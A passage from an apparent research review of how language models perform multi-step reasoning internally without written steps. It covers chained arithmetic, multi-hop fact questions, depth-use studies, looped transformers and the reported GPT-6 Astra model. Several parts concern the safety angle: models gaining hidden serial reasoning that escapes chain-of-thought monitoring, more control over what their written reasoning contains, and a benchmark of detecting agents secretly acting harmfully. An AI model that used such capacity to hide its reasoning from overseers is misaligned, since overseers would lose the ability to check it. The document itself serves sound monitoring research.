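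The results for reversed equations fit neither explanation well. The order of signed numbers does not affect their sum, yet Qwen's accuracy on five variables fell from 65 to 15 per cent. A model that computes each value at the end of its equation would lose much of its accuracy, because it could not compute any value until it reached the last equation, E = 8. Qwen may therefore have computed some of the steps at earlier positions, which Yu did not examine.

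### What a probe can miss

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) shows that a probe can fail to read information that is present in a model's activity. Changing a digit stated in a word problem measurably changed the activity at the last token in four models. But a probe that saw one prompt at a time identified the digit with at most 52 per cent accuracy, even after training on 45,000 questions. This is less of a problem for Yu's study, because Merin's probes read the numbers almost perfectly when prompts differed only in their numbers, as Yu's prompts mostly did.

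Merin also tested whether a model carries an intermediate result forward to the answer, using Qwen2.5-7B and problems from Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, concludes that models have not derived the answer when they finish reading a question and compute the sub-answers while writing out their reasoning. Suppose the model has to answer "a = 5 + b, b = 2 + 1" directly. Merin takes a second problem whose answer is also 8, "a = 4 + b, b = 3 + 1", and copies the model's activity on it into the first problem, in every layer, at all five positions between the equation for b and the token just before the answer. If those positions carry the value of b, which is 4 in the second problem, the model should now add 5 and 4 and answer 9 instead of 8.

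This happened in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of pairs. When Merin copied the activity at the digit that differed between the two equations for b, the answer changed as predicted in 88 to 90 per cent of pairs. The model therefore did not pass b along by itself after reading its equation. The digits in the question stayed important until layer 23 of 28, so the model seems to form the answer late, perhaps from a memorised table of three-digit combinations. When the two problems had different answers, the copied activity produced the other problem's answer in 8 per cent of pairs, so there may also be a weak early trace of the answer itself.

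A standard probe identified b from the activity at the question's last token with up to 58 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for always choosing the most common value. But replacing all the activity at that token did not affect the answer, so the probe result alone would have been misleading.

Some evidence of intermediate results also comes from an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) gave it expressions such as "2 + 3 * 3 =" and applied the logit lens to each layer. In 63.6 per cent of the 4,401 expressions that the model got right, the intermediate result (9 in this example) was the top-scoring token at some point between layers 16 and 27. It always reached the top directly after an MLP rather than after attention.

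The researchers did not change the 9 to see whether the answer would change from 11, so they haven't shown that the model uses the 9. The 9 could instead be a rejected answer, as it partly was when Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out (4 + 5) * 3.

### Equations in a fixed order and in a shuffled one

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style network from scratch to control what it learned. They used chained sums of one to five steps, with each result taken as the remainder after division by 23. They removed test problems whose opening steps, beyond the first, also occurred in training, so that the network could not reuse memorised results.

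When the equations always came in the order of the calculation, the network solved every test problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99 per cent of six-step problems and about 90 per cent of seven-step problems, although its training included none that long. Activation patching showed that the influence of the first number moved from the end of one equation to the end of the next at progressively higher layers.

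Two further experiments support the view that the network was passing on intermediate results. In one, the researchers changed the numbers in the first two equations but kept the second result the same, as in changing "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3" to "a = 6 + 1, b = a − 2". Copying activity between these versions had an effect in the first two steps and little effect afterwards, as expected if later steps depend only on b. In the other, they limited how far back each token could attend. The network failed completely when tokens could attend only to the six tokens of the current equation, but recovered quickly once they could also attend to the previous equation's result.

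They then trained the same kind of network on equations in shuffled order. Its accuracy on five-step problems was only about 40 per cent, even when the test equations were in the right order. Most of the errors came from equations that subtract a variable from a number:

| Equations that subtract a variable | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 1 | 83% | 33% | 20% |
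| 2 | 35% | 8% | 4% |
| 3 | – | 12% | 5% |
| 4 | – | – | 3% |

These figures are for equations in the right order. With 23 possible answers, guessing would score about 4 per cent. About a third of the five-step problems in the data contain no such equation, which accounts for most of the network's 40 per cent score.

These equations matter because they can reverse the signs of numbers that appear earlier. If b = a − 3 in the opening example becomes b = 10 − a, then b is 2 and c is 6, and substitution gives c = 10 − 6 − 2 + 4, with the 6 and the 2 now negative. A model that just adds the numbers with their written signs will get this wrong, whereas a step-by-step solver only has to subtract a from 10 instead of 3 from a. Accordingly, the number of such equations made little difference to the network trained on a fixed order.

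The test detects a crude shortcut, but not every parallel method. A term keeps its sign if an even number of later steps subtract the running result, and changes sign if an odd number do. A network could work out all the signs at once, then add the signed terms and get every problem right without any intermediate results. The patching and attention experiments are therefore better evidence of serial computation than the accuracy figures.

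Shuffling the equations also makes the step-by-step method harder to learn, because the network has to match each variable to the equation that defines it before it can calculate anything. In a fixed order, each step uses the result just before it, so the network doesn't need the variables' names. Ordinary training produced a serial method when that method was simple, even though a parallel one would also have worked.

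Lin and colleagues also told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to answer three-step problems directly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent with no subtracted variables to about 30 per cent with two, and it did better on nine-step problems with none than on three-step problems with two. The other models also failed when two equations subtracted a variable, but the order of the equations mattered much less. These models date from 2024. By 2026 the best models could multiply four-digit numbers almost perfectly without written steps, so they may well do better on chained sums too.

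### How far up the layers the work goes

Another approach is to study how many layers a model uses to build one result on another, without tracking particular intermediate values. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) did this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B. Most of their measurements use ten randomly chosen problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

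In one experiment, researchers skipped a layer by passing its input on unchanged, then measured how much the contributions of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had large effects, while skipping one in the second half changed the model's prediction but had little effect on the layers after it. The late layers therefore seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of each other. Skipping a late layer for part of the text also had hardly any effect on the tokens that followed, so late layers are unlikely to produce intermediate results that are used at later tokens.

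The experiment does not rule out serial computation in the first half of the model's layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, that half has 40 layers, far more than a three-step sum needs. The researchers recorded the largest effect across prompts to avoid missing layers that matter only occasionally, but ten prompts is a small sample for finding rare behaviour.

They next tested how deep into the network each part of the question still affects the answer. In residual erasure, they replaced the activity at one token in one layer with an average from other text, and measured the change in the answer. If a model solves the opening example at the last token and fetches each number only when that number is needed, then erasing the 4, which it adds last, should matter in higher layers than erasing the 6. In Llama 3.1, all the numbers in an arithmetic problem mattered until about the middle of the network and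 then stopped mattering together. The Qwen 3 models used more layers, but the number of layers again did not depend on the step.

This is evidence against the model fetching numbers one at a time. But a model could copy all the numbers to the last token early on and then combine them there in sequence, in which case erasing the originals afterward would have no effect. The erasure results also come from individual problems, and the researchers describe the results as less clear for a question that chained two facts.

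To compare many problems, they summarised the layers' effects in a depth score:

depth score = (1 × e₁ + 2 × e₂ + … + L × e_L) ÷ (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_L)

Here L is the number of layers and e₁ to e_L are the effects of skipping each layer. In a model with four layers, effects of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give a score of 1.67, and effects of 1, 2, 2 and 1 give 2.5. If harder problems needed longer chains of computation, their scores should be higher. With 20 examples at each level, the scores did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of chained facts in a question.

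A flat score rules out a large shift towards later layers on these questions. It is weaker evidence about serial computation, because a problem can be difficult without needing more dependent steps. The score also measures only effects on later tokens, so it leaves out the computation at one token that predicts the next. A model could use that computation to answer a chained sum directly.

Their last experiment compared a shallow model with a deeper one by training a linear map from each layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B (28 layers) to each layer of Qwen2.5 14B (48 layers). Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers. If it did the smaller model's work and then went further, its last layers should have had no good match. The experiment covers only one pair of models, and the match might miss an important intermediate result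 that contributes little to the overall activity.

Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Its early layers did not seem to build on one another, and it mostly combined information across tokens from around layer 40 onward. Small transformers that the researchers trained from scratch on arithmetic were another exception. They used more layers for later steps, especially when they did not also have to learn to predict the questions. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of data had only a marginal effect. So transformers can learn to use more layers for later steps, and the limited use of depth in other models may come partly from what they learn in general training.

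### Do harder problems use more layers?

Later studies both support and qualify these results. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured the layer at which Qwen2.5 models stop building new features and start refining their predictions. This layer was at roughly the same fraction of the model's depth in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on easy and hard tasks, and before and after training on long written reasoning. The last result suggests that reasoning models improve by writing more steps rather than by doing more computation in each forward pass.

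Hu and colleagues describe their measures as simple and somewhat unstable. In one 28-layer model, one measure placed the change at 75 per cent of the depth on common-sense questions, 89 per cent on contest mathematics and 7 per cent on school mathematics. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) similarly concludes that most layers do not combine results from earlier layers into more complex ones.

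*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that models that gained layers gradually during training had higher depth scores than ordinary models on the same two kinds of question Csordás and colleagues used.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* by Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) is the most direct reply. They argue that earlier studies defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens to detect small differences. In their test, the model read a short story linking two people through two to ten family relations, then completed a sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's" with one word.

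In some of the larger pretrained models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the logit lens showed correct answers several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Patching also showed that when the story was longer, models began combining information from different parts of the text in earlier layers. Curth and colleagues call this limited evidence that pretrained models adapt their use of depth.

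The evidence was clearer after training on the task. When the researchers retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models, the right answer appeared in later layers for longer stories, but the models did worse on stories longer than any in training. When they adjusted only the attention weights, and only slightly, the models handled those longer stories well, but the right answer did not appear in later layers as stories got longer. Using more layers for longer stories was therefore not associated with a more general method.

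A story's length is also an imperfect measure of how many serial steps it needs. If Jim is Kenneth's grandson and Juan is Jim's brother, then Juan is also Kenneth's grandson, so the extra relation doesn't change the answer. For many stories, a model could add up the generations and note the last person's sex, another sum it can do in parallel.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some researchers try to get around the limit of depth by giving a model extra steps that it doesn't write in words. Before it answers, the model produces a few internal vectors, each of which becomes input for the next. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied one such method, CODI, which trains the same network both to write out the steps and to use hidden vectors instead. When the network uses hidden vectors, it learns to give the right answer and to match the internal state it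 has just before the answer when it writes out the steps.

They trained small networks, usually with three layers and six hidden vectors, to update a number repeatedly:

new value = old value × next input + 1, keeping the remainder after division by 50

With inputs 3, 7 and 4, the values are 3, then 3 × 7 + 1 = 22, then 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which leaves 39 after division by 50. On problems with two updates like this one, the researchers could use the logit lens to read the intermediate value, here 22, from all six hidden vectors. When they corrupted the second input, restoring the activity at the marker just before the vectors brought back the right answer. Information about the last input went directly to the answer position, where the network combined it with the intermediate value.

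Both intermediate values appeared in problems with three updates, but only the last one or two appeared in problems with four or more, even those with 31. Giving the network up to 20 hidden vectors, or more layers, did not produce a longer chain, so a shortage of serial steps is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Liang and Pan think that the network skips the early values because they often hardly matter. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 turns 7, 12 and 17 all into 20, so later steps can't depend on which of them it was. Any input that shares a factor with 50 merges values in this way. If the inputs are random numbers from 1 to 49, the chance that none of the last five does so is only about 1 per cent. When the divisor is a prime number, no input merges values, and the early ones always matter. The accuracies, in per cent, for some of the divisors were:

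| Divisor | Steps written out | Hidden vectors | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100.0 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 47 (prime) | 90.9 | 8.3 | 2.1 |
| 48 | 100.0 | 91.1 | 45.6 |
| 50 | 100.0 | 44.0 | 25.8 |

With prime divisors, the hidden vectors no longer contained even the last intermediate value. The network thus did well only when it could ignore most of the chain. The prime 43 is a less clear case, because the network that wrote out its steps also scored only 28.7 per cent.

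The task can be solved in parallel, although Liang and Pan call it strictly sequential. Multiplying by 7 and adding 1, then multiplying by 4 and adding 1, is the same as multiplying by 28 and adding 5. A network could therefore combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the results in the same way, and finish 31 updates in five rounds. The networks with hidden vectors apparently learned neither this method nor the full serial one. A three-layer network trained only on answers did represent each intermediate value at the next input, but a five-layer version did not.

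## Questions that chain several facts without written steps

A model could do most of the chained sums in the previous section in parallel by rearranging them. Questions that chain facts are harder to rearrange. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", a model has to find John Lennon before it can look up whom he married. Each lookup is called a hop, and Lennon, the intermediate answer that the question leaves out, is called the bridge entity. If the model first writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", it has only one lookup left, but if it has to answer at once, it must do both lookups internally, one after the other.

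### How memory can imitate a second hop

The answer "Yoko Ono" doesn't show that a model made both hops. Many texts mention "Imagine" and Ono together, so training could have linked the song directly to her, much as it links France to Paris. The model would then need only one lookup. Familiar descriptions cause a similar problem. "The 17th US president" is such a common way of referring to Andrew Johnson that asking for the 17th president's birthday is close to a one-hop question.

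Training sets are too large for researchers to find and remove every such pairing. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". To teach the skill, they fine-tuned models on both facts from 450 of the chains and on the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered with and without written steps. For the other 243 chains, the models saw only the two separate facts in training, and the two-hop questions were kept for the test. With 30 phrasings of each item, this gave 68,580 training examples.

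Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o learned the single facts. They did well on the test questions when they wrote out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Without written steps, Llama and Qwen did not give the right city a higher probability than cities taken at random from the other test answers.

The order of the layers is one possible reason, but it doesn't seem to explain the failure fully. A forward pass goes through the layers once, so the model can use the bridge entity only if it stores the second fact in a later layer than the first. If Llama finds Hay in layer 20 but stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10, it finds Hay too late. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, so accuracy should have been around 50 per cent. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order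 by training the first facts into Llama's early layers and the second facts into later ones, but accuracy stayed near chance. Adding a training objective that made the bridge entity readable in layer 10 didn't help either, although similar help had enabled Bai and colleagues' small network to multiply.

The same models could combine two invented facts that appeared together in one training document or in the prompt. They could also often combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could say who created Kevin's favourite programming language.

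The first success is ambiguous, because training on a document that contains both facts could also link Russ directly to Showing. The Kevin example is more convincing, since no training text connected Kevin with the creator of Python. Success on that example shows that these models have enough layers for two hops. They probably fail on two invented facts more because of how fine-tuning stores new facts than because of a general inability to chain facts.

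### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues traced a two-hop lookup in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals in general. These features and the Texas features activate features that promote "Austin".

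The researchers next replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku output "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople".

A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce any of these answers. The transfers between formats in Llama 3 may have carried a finished answer into the new run, but this experiment did not, because the researchers replaced only the features for the state and left those that promote a particular city alone. The second lookup therefore depends on the result of the first. This is one of the clearest demonstrations of a serial step inside a language model.

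The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Haiku seems to use this memorised pairing and the two-hop route at the same time, and their effects add up in the logits. The demonstration covers only two hops between very familiar facts.

### Three hops, and the cost of a dependent step

Researchers can make direct links unlikely by connecting unrelated facts through a number. Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, but few texts would mention Tesla and radon together for that reason. A 2026 test used many questions of this kind, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, or who won a Nobel Prize in the year given by 1900 plus some element's atomic number. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5 per cent. The models had to answer immediately:

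| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four hops. The result for Gemini 3 Pro is less certain, because its written reasoning can't be switched off. The test used its prompt to discourage reasoning and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. If the service sometimes failed to report the reasoning, Gemini's scores are too high.

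The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were measured with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, added after the question. Without filler, Gemini scored 46 per cent on two-hop questions and 18 per cent on three-hop questions. Filler gives an ordinary transformer more positions at which to compute in parallel but no more layers, so the longest possible chain of lookups stays the same. Gemini still answered almost twice as many three-hop questions correctly with filler, so a lack of depth can't explain why it missed those additional questions without it.

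Recalling the facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When the prompt listed all the possible facts for each hop and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and over 75 per cent of the four-hop questions. Links in a list are also easier to follow in parallel, because a model can combine neighbouring links in pairs, like the repeated updates in the previous section.

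Two questions that the researcher Leo Gao proposed in 2023 separate parallel from serial work more clearly. The first asks for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. A model can look up 92 and 76 at the same time and then add them. Opus 4.5 correctly answered 168 in all 128 attempts. The second asks which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The model has to find the sum, 82, before it can look up the element, lead. Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times, while Gemini 3 Pro got it right in 80 per cent of attempts with filler.

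The same gap appeared on larger sets of such questions. Opus 4.5 got 85.7 per cent of the sums right, but only 7.3 per cent when it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.0 to 36.0 per cent. The two sets drew on slightly different facts, but that difference can hardly explain drops this large. Matching an atomic number to an element is easy by itself, so most of the drop must come from having to do it after the sum, in the same forward pass.

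### Measuring unwritten reasoning in minutes

Hops can only be counted in questions that consist of lookups. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, compares models on a wider range of tasks by using the time people need for the same tasks. The study, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and several partners, covers 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 and 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The researchers used prompts and output restrictions to stop the models from writing any reasoning before answering. They took human solving times from existing data or small trials where possible, and otherwise had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate them.

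For each model, they then fitted a curve to its success on tasks of different lengths. One way to write it is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of three minutes and b equal to 1, a model would solve 80 per cent of 45-second tasks and 20 per cent of 12-minute tasks.

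GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The interval is wide partly because a model's success depends on the type of task as well as its length, so the estimate shifts with the mix of benchmarks. The trend over time is also uncertain. Ward and colleagues estimate that the horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with an interval from 167 to 691 days. When they used only questions with measured human times, the estimate was similar, at 349 days, but the upper end of the interval rose to 1,883 days.

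They also used a measure that does not involve people: the smallest number of tokens of written reasoning with which OpenAI's o3-mini could solve each question. By this measure, GPT-5.5 can solve questions without written reasoning that take o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and this figure has doubled every 437 days. The interval for the doubling time is narrower, from 341 to 571 days, but it leaves out uncertainty in the token counts.

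Neither measure counts serial steps. A task can take a person a long time just because there is a lot to read. Most of the main estimate's evidence on tasks longer than half an hour comes from a benchmark in which the model reads a record of an AI agent's work and judges whether the agent was secretly doing something harmful. A person reads the record line by line, while a transformer processes all the lines at once. A longer horizon can therefore reflect better recall or more parallel computation rather than longer chains of dependent steps.

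### GPT-6 Astra and four or five hops

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. That week, the news site The Information reported that part of the model is a looped transformer. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) explains that an ordinary transformer sends each token through its layers once, while a looped one sends it through the same block of layers several times before producing any text, feeding the output of each pass into the next. This makes the model deeper without adding weights.

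Shortly afterwards, Subramani tested Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions that Subramani had made up. The models were instructed to give the answer in their first token, without reasoning. Subramani ran 22 of the prompts 20 times and the other two 50 times on each model, for a total of 540 answers per model. OpenAI's service reported no reasoning tokens for any of them.

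The most informative prompts are four versions of one question. The shortest asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one after whom Belgrade's airport is named. The longer versions replace Belgrade with a description that the model has to work out first:

| Starting point | Astra | Sol | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
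| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

If finding the inventor, counting the letters and finding the element count as one hop each, the versions have three, four, five and six hops. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when at least one of the facts is fairly obscure, and Sol's at two to three.

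The percentages are less precise than they look. Repeating a prompt shows how consistently a model answers that question, not how well it would answer other questions with as many hops. The difference between 70 and 62 per cent could be due to chance. Surnames also tend to have between four and nine letters, so a model that guessed a typical length would sometimes name the right element. Astra's 20 per cent on the longest version, four correct answers out of 20, is therefore weak evidence that it made all six hops.

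Some chains may also have shortcuts. Another pair of questions asks for a physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as a grain. One version describes the grain as the one used to brew sake, and the other as the one used to brew the national drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on white. Astra got both right every time, while Sol scored 0 and 5 per cent. The second version has more hops, but Japan and rice are so closely associated that a model could skip the drink. Despite these doubts, Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts, and on several the difference was far too large to be chance.

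Other tests also show that Astra is a large step up. One test in the UK AI Security Institute's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) used competition mathematics. According to a Chinese news article on the results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take strong competition students an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

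Astra's horizon is harder to estimate on the benchmarks that Ward and colleagues used. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT time horizon* reports results on 37 of them. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten, so there were too few hard tasks to show where its success rate falls to half. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted horizon was 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Their overall guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

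This guess depends heavily on the imaginary failures. With other assumptions about their number and length, the central estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. Astra also might not score zero on every two-hour task, since it got more than half right on the longest real one. Even the lower end of the researchers' range is five times GPT-5.5's horizon from only months earlier. Before Astra, Ward and colleagues had projected that models would reach about 25 minutes in 2030.

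The improvement is uneven across benchmarks. Without written reasoning, Astra solved 77 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems, against 39 per cent for GPT-5.5. On chains of up to ten links listed in the prompt, it got everything right, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-5.5. (Ten such links take only four rounds if a model joins them in pairs.) But it solved only 31 per cent of sudoku puzzles, up from 25 per cent, and 15 per cent of KenKen puzzles, in which numbers in a grid have to satisfy several sums at once. Despite its half-hour horizon, Astra also fails multi-hop questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes, as Subramani notes.

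### Why looping could help with hops

Looping could remove the problem with the order of the layers. In an ordinary transformer, a fact stored in layer 10 can't be retrieved once the computation has reached layer 20. A looped transformer runs layer 10 again, so it has another chance to retrieve the fact. Subramani suggests that these repeated chances may be why Astra does so well.

A simplified calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that a model stores every fact in a single layer, that these layers are different and in random order, and that the loop covers all of them. With one pass, the model can answer only if the facts happen to lie in the order in which it needs them. With more passes, it can start a new pass whenever the next fact lies in an earlier layer. The share of questions it could answer would be:

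| Passes | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 4% | 1% |
| 2 | 100% | 83% | 50% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 78% |

Under these assumptions, a second pass through the same layers helps much more than doubling the number of different layers, which would still leave the facts in random order. Real models probably store many facts in more than one place, and the order of the layers did not cause the failures in the models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned. Still, the calculation shows that a few loops could greatly increase the number of hops a model can make.

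Looping may also change what the layers learn to do. *From Growing to Looping* compares looping with growing a model by duplicating its middle layers during training, the technique from the previous section that raised models' depth scores. It concludes that both work because they push the model to refine its answer step by step.

The number of loops Astra uses is not public. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses three or four. Among published models, the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn was trained with an average of 32 loops and can run with 64, while Ouro uses four and the larger Loopie uses two. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the depth of the computation in its current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra's total depth is not exceptional. Raschka calls looping a "tiny architectural tweak" that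 should not get the credit for Astra's performance.

It is unclear exactly what Pachocki's figure measures. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes counting the longest path through a model's computation that never passes through readable text. In an ordinary transformer, this path can't keep growing with the length of the text, because a layer can read only what lower layers computed at earlier tokens.

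Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, points out that some looped models could break this rule. To save memory, they let later loops overwrite what earlier loops stored for other tokens to read. With ten loops and room for five, the sixth loop would replace the first loop's results. The first loop at the next token would then read the sixth loop's output from the previous token, so chains could grow longer with every token. The Huginn design allows this sharing. Nobody outside OpenAI has shown that Astra uses it, and Pachocki's statement seems to imply that it doesn't.

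### Recurrence, general ability or familiar questions

Before running the multi-hop test, Subramani suspected contamination, meaning that OpenAI had trained Astra on the test problems. The multi-hop test used new questions, so contamination is unlikely to explain at least those results. Baert went further and randomly generated long chains of calculations, whose answers a model can't have memorised. Each calculation updated one of a few variables. Astra could handle about four times as many steps as Sol, and seven times as many as GPT-4, before its success rate fell to half.

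A model can still find shortcuts in these questions. Baert found that Astra could predict some results without doing every step, because multiplication and division make some answers much more likely than others. Two new versions of the test used only operations that can produce any value. One consisted of swaps between variables, and the other mixed addition, subtraction and a bit-by-bit comparison called exclusive or. All the models did worse, but Astra still managed about three times as many steps as the others. The mixed operations are the better test of serial work, because a model could combine swaps in pairs and so do them in parallel, while the mixed operations have no obvious shortcut of this kind.

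OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms the improvement, reporting that the set of tasks the model can do without written reasoning is "greatly expanded compared to prior models", including tasks that require an immediate numeric answer. OpenAI is also confident that changes to the architecture do not explain a related finding, that Astra has more control over what its written reasoning contains. That control increased along with the ability to do tasks without written reasoning, so the statement gives some indirect support to the view that looping isn't responsible for the extra hops either.

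According to Subramani, OpenAI's explanation is that Astra is simply more intelligent. Subramani objects that this doesn't identify a mechanism, since something in the model must allow it to retrieve more facts in sequence. But general improvement could provide that mechanism. Csordás and colleagues found that the later layers of Llama 3.1 70B hardly build on one another, so a better-trained model of the same depth could chain more facts by making better use of its later layers. Scores on two-hop and three-hop questions also rose from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro, before Astra, so looping can't be the only way for models to improve.

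Astra can't separate these two explanations, because it differs from Sol in both training and design. A fair test would be to train a looped and an ordinary model on the same data, with the same total depth, and compare them on new multi-hop questions. If looping is responsible, the looped model should do best on exactly the questions for which the ordinary one stores the facts in the wrong order.

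## Whether training prefers cheap parallel computation

Training has a speed bias if it favours solutions that need less computation, especially fewer serial steps. The heuristics in Llama 3 and other models look like evidence for such a bias. The strength of that evidence depends on what computation the heuristics save and whether something other than a speed bias could have produced them.

### What a cheap method saves

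A method can take fewer serial steps, perform fewer operations in total, or use fewer neurons. Reducing one of these doesn't always reduce the others, and can increase them. Adding numbers in pairs, for example, takes fewer serial steps than adding them one at a time, but just as many additions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a table of answers to every possible input can represent any function of n inputs in about n steps, but its size grows exponentially with n. With 40 yes-or-no inputs, it would have about a trillion entries. For this reason they limit a circuit's size when they define its depth.

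A standard transformer performs the same operations on a token whatever the task. Llama 3 8B always runs all 32 layers and all 14,336 neurons in each, so a method that reaches the answer by layer 10 saves no computation. The loss, the penalty that training reduces, depends on the prediction and not on how long the computation takes. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes speed as traditionally a hard cap set by the model's size, not a gradual preference.

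Any pressure to save computation must therefore come from competition for neurons and layers. The competition is clearer for neurons, since one that detects numbers ending in 8 is less available for French grammar. It is weaker for layers, because while a calculation runs through 15 layers, other neurons in those layers can compute something else. The number of layers a calculation takes matters only if a later step needs the result sooner or the model runs out of layers.

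But serial steps can also use up neurons. A computer program can run the same instructions in a loop, whereas an ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer. A transformer that processed three columns of digits in three successive layers would have to store the rule for a column three times. (Looped models avoid this.) Training could therefore favour parallel methods because they use fewer neurons, even if it had no preference for speed.

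The heuristics in Llama 3 8B don't look economical in neurons, however. The circuit for one operator uses about 3,200 neurons over 16 layers, or 0.7 per cent of all the model's MLP neurons. Each has three sets of 4,096 weights, so together they contain about 39 million numbers, although the same neurons also do other work. Column addition takes four lines:

1. Start at the right-hand column with a carry of zero.
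2. Add the two digits and the carry.
3. Write down the last digit of the total and carry the rest.
4. Move one column left and repeat until no digits remain.

The four lines of instructions for column addition, together with a table of 55 single-digit sums, work for numbers of any length. The set of heuristics is broad and takes a long time to describe, but it needs few sequential steps. This comparison slightly understates how long a full description of column addition would be, because the four lines assume a reader who can already find digits and follow a loop. A transformer that reads 226 as one token would also have to store the digits of every such token.

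### Other explanations for the heuristics

Llama 3 8B has enough layers to subtract three-digit numbers column by column, but training instead produced rules that mostly run in parallel. The argument for a speed bias is that training therefore seems to favour methods with few serial steps, and would presumably do so outside arithmetic too.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that language models learn both shallow heuristics and deeper algorithms, and fall back on the heuristics when they have too little computation for an answer. They cite Nikankin and colleagues for the heuristics, but that study tested only immediate answers, so it doesn't show that Llama 3 has a deeper method it would use with more time.

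One alternative explanation is that the fixed number of layers forces models to work in parallel. Redwood Research gives an approximate formula for the longest chain of elementary operations in a standard transformer's forward pass:

steps ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

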